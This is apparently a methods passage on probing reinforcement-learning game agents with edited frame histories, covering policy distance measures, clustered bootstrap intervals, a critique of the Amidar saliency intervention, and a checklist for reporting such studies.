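Total variation is easy to explain, since it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same group of actions. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Avery and colleagues use, can compare many agents at once. Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if an action goes from zero probability to a positive one, and its value depends on which history comes first. It is best to choose the measure before seeing the results.

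If two actions do the same thing in the game, the tester should add their probabilities together first. Otherwise, a switch between two equivalent buttons would count as a response. A distance measures only the size of a change, so the tester should also report whether the paddle became more or less likely to move towards the ball.

States from the same episode are not independent, and treating them as separate samples makes a result look too certain. Suppose a tester takes five states from each of 40 episodes and runs all four histories from every state. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing 40 episodes at random, with repeats allowed. Each drawn episode should bring all five of its states and all four histories for each state. Hristov and colleagues keep related conditions together in this way. For a set of six comparisons, they use 99.17% intervals instead of 95%, which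 keeps the chance that any of the six is wrong at or below 5%. Comparing every pair of the four histories also takes six comparisons, so the tester could use the same intervals.

These intervals describe one trained agent. Avery and colleagues found that agents trained by the same method often chose different actions after the same edit, even when they scored well. Testing a claim about a training method therefore requires several separately trained agents, and the tester should report how much their responses vary.

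### Rereading the Amidar experiment

Atrey and colleagues sort interventions into three classes. A distortion changes only pixels. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but leaves the concept under study intact, such as reflecting a scene across a line of symmetry. A fat-hand intervention, such as teleporting the agent, changes that concept too.

The last two classes depend on what the tester wants to study. Shifting the ball in every frame preserves its speed but not its position. In a study of position, moving the ball while leaving the old frames in the stack unchanged is a fat-hand intervention. The three classes don't cover earlier frames, so a tester has to check those separately.

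In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed to stand out on saliency maps. To test this, Atrey and colleagues moved the marked enemies closer or farther away at every step. On one type of map, the slopes relating saliency to distance for the five enemies were between −0.033 and 0.013, and none was statistically significant. They concluded that distance had very little effect on saliency.

Frames from before each edit could have affected this result. The agents used the network design of Mnih and colleagues, which normally takes four stacked frames. If old frames stayed in the stack, an enemy that moved to an unrelated place at every step would appear to leap around the board. The paper doesn't describe how the stack was handled, so this explanation can't be relied on without checking the released code.

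There is some evidence against that explanation in the paper's data. The researchers also measured 1,000 frames of unedited play, where no edit could have left old frames behind. On the same type of map, the slopes were between −0.008 and 0.004, so the relationship was weak even when nobody had moved an enemy.

The larger problem is that the slopes from the edited games are imprecise. The reported slopes and p-values imply standard errors of about 0.03 to 0.05, several times the largest slope in unedited play, so the intervention could rule out a large effect but not one as small as those in unedited play. On maps made by blurring the screen, all five enemies were more salient in unedited play when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the intervention, this relationship was significant for only one enemy (p = 0.01), but the slopes were again much less precise.

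The experiment also measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided enemies. A test of avoidance would compare the agent's actions with an enemy near and far, using consistent histories for both. Moving enemies at every step would create another problem for a recurrent agent, because its memory would never receive a consistent run of frames. Atrey and colleagues' warning about repeated edits on such agents applies here too.

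### When a broken history suggests the wrong goal

A broken history can hide an agent's goal. Suppose a CoinRun agent receives four stacked frames and its goal is to reach the coin, which is on its right. The tester draws the coin on the left instead, starting with the newest frame. If a filter gives the frames weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, oldest first, its response to the coin is 0.6 at the old place and 0.4 at the new one. The agent may keep going right, and the tester may conclude that its only goal is to reach the end of the level. One step later, the responses are 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent may turn around. By the fourth step, the old coin is gone from the stack.

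An agent with memory could make the same mistake for longer, because it may remember where the coin was. Going there would be a reasonable way to pursue a coin it can no longer see.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose another agent has no interest in coins but has learned to jump when something rushes towards it. The tester edits only the newest frame, moving a coin from 40 pixels ahead of the agent to 10. The coin appears to approach at 30 pixels per step, so the agent jumps. The tester may conclude that the agent jumped to get the coin.

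If the agent has no memory, drawing the coin in its new place in every frame and correcting for the moving camera removes both problems. For a claim about goals, it is even better to run a whole episode from an edited start. The tester should also state the claim precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. Atrey and colleagues examined 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three.

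### When an inconsistent edit is the right tool

A tester can make an inconsistent edit by changing one frame and rerunning the network, without a simulator or replay. This makes it practical to try thousands of positions and use the results to decide which consistent edits are worth building. The blurring method for saliency maps makes its edits this way.

They also measure local sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when only one part of the input changes. If moving the ball by one pixel in the second-oldest frame changes the action probabilities, the agent uses that frame. This holds even if the ball could never have moved that way.

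Finding out how an agent computes motion often requires frames that contradict each other. For example, an agent that uses the ball's last step and one that uses its average step play the same way until they see a stack in which the last and average steps differ. Hristov and colleagues used the same idea when they reversed the actions but kept the frames, since only a model that uses the actions would then predict worse.

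Some broken histories also occur outside the laboratory. A camera can drop a frame or deliver one late, and an attacker may be able to alter only the newest image. A tester studying how the agent handles these cases should reproduce them as they occur in practice.

### What a study should report

- The agent's stack length, frame skip, padding and preprocessing, and whether it has a memory.
- Which frames the edit changed, whether the game or the tester drew them, and what happened to older frames and any memory.
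- The implied velocities and accelerations, next to their range in unedited play.
- The checks on the history, with their thresholds and how often they flag unedited play.
- The response at each decision step to the edited history, the sham edit and the consistent histories used for comparison.
- The distance measure and the direction of each change.
- The number of agents, episodes and states, and how the tester calculated the uncertainty.
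- Whether the conclusion concerns sensitivity to a frame, the use of motion or the agent's goal.
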